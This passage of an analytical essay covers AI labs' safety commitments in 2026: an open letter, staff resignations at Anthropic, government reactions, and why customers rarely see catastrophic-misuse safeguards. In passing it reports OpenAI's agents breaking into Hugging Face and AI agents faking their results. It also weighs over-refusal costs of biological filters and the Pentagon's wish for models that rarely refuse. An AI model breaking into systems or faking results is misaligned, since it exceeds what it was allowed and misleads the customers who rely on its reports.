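Unlike the letter about the Pentagon, this one didn't oppose the signatories' employers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, which made signing easy but also makes the letter poor evidence that staff can force a company to do something expensive. Its main value may have been to show people at each company how many of their competitors' senior researchers shared their worries. In experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, that kind of shared understanding helped groups abandon a bad norm, provided most members wanted to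 change.

In September the heads of the leading companies backed a slowdown, and in November Anthropic and OpenAI made detailed proposals. The letter may have made these steps easier. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face shortly before the letter appeared, and that incident could explain both the letter's success and much of what followed.

The government's first responses were unenthusiastic. In early September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In the same article, New York legislator Alex Bores complained that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. If he is right, OpenAI was resisting much more immediate oversight while supporting a future international system.

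### Resignations

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more public attention than the letter. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Emil Michael dismissed the warning, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

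Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. The resignation may have affected the timing, but Anthropic is unlikely to have designed the plan in four days, and METR had already tried an embedded assessment at Anthropic in March.

Coxon's testimony is good evidence of what some people inside Anthropic believe, especially since colleagues who still worked there confirmed it. It is weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because insiders cannot reliably calculate that either. He also cannot tell us what OpenAI would have done if Anthropic had been more careful. His departure shows that the recruitment mechanism can work against Anthropic, since people who join for its caution may leave when they stop believing in it.

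Departing employees have changed company policy when their demand was specific and easy to meet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign. Within a week OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar terms, and that it had begun removing them on 1 June. The scandal at OpenAI seems to have improved a practice at Anthropic, a safety-focused developer.

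### What customers can and can't see

Customers notice when an AI agent fakes its results, and they can switch to another supplier. But they see almost nothing of the protection against catastrophic misuse, apart from the occasional refusal.

If a filter against biological weapons wrongly blocks one legitimate question in 200, a laboratory that asks 1,000 such questions a day gets five refusals, and a competitor's salesperson can demonstrate a model that answers all five. If the filter stops a terrorist, the laboratory will probably never hear about it, and it would have been just as safe if it had bought the competitor's model.

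Constantin reported Amodei as saying that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes cite this strictness when competing for customers. Amodei was listing Anthropic's sacrifices, so the remark makes the company look good. But it is more believable than his claim about recruits, because it also concedes that caution can give competitors a selling point.

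The Pentagon, a very large customer, also treated safeguards as a defect. The appeals court accepted its concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one contract document released by the government described special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. OpenAI says it rejected the wording, but even a rejected draft shows that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse.

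Customers hadn't asked for the stronger biological safeguards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google adopted in 2025. A company that quietly loosened its filters today would probably please more customers than it lost.
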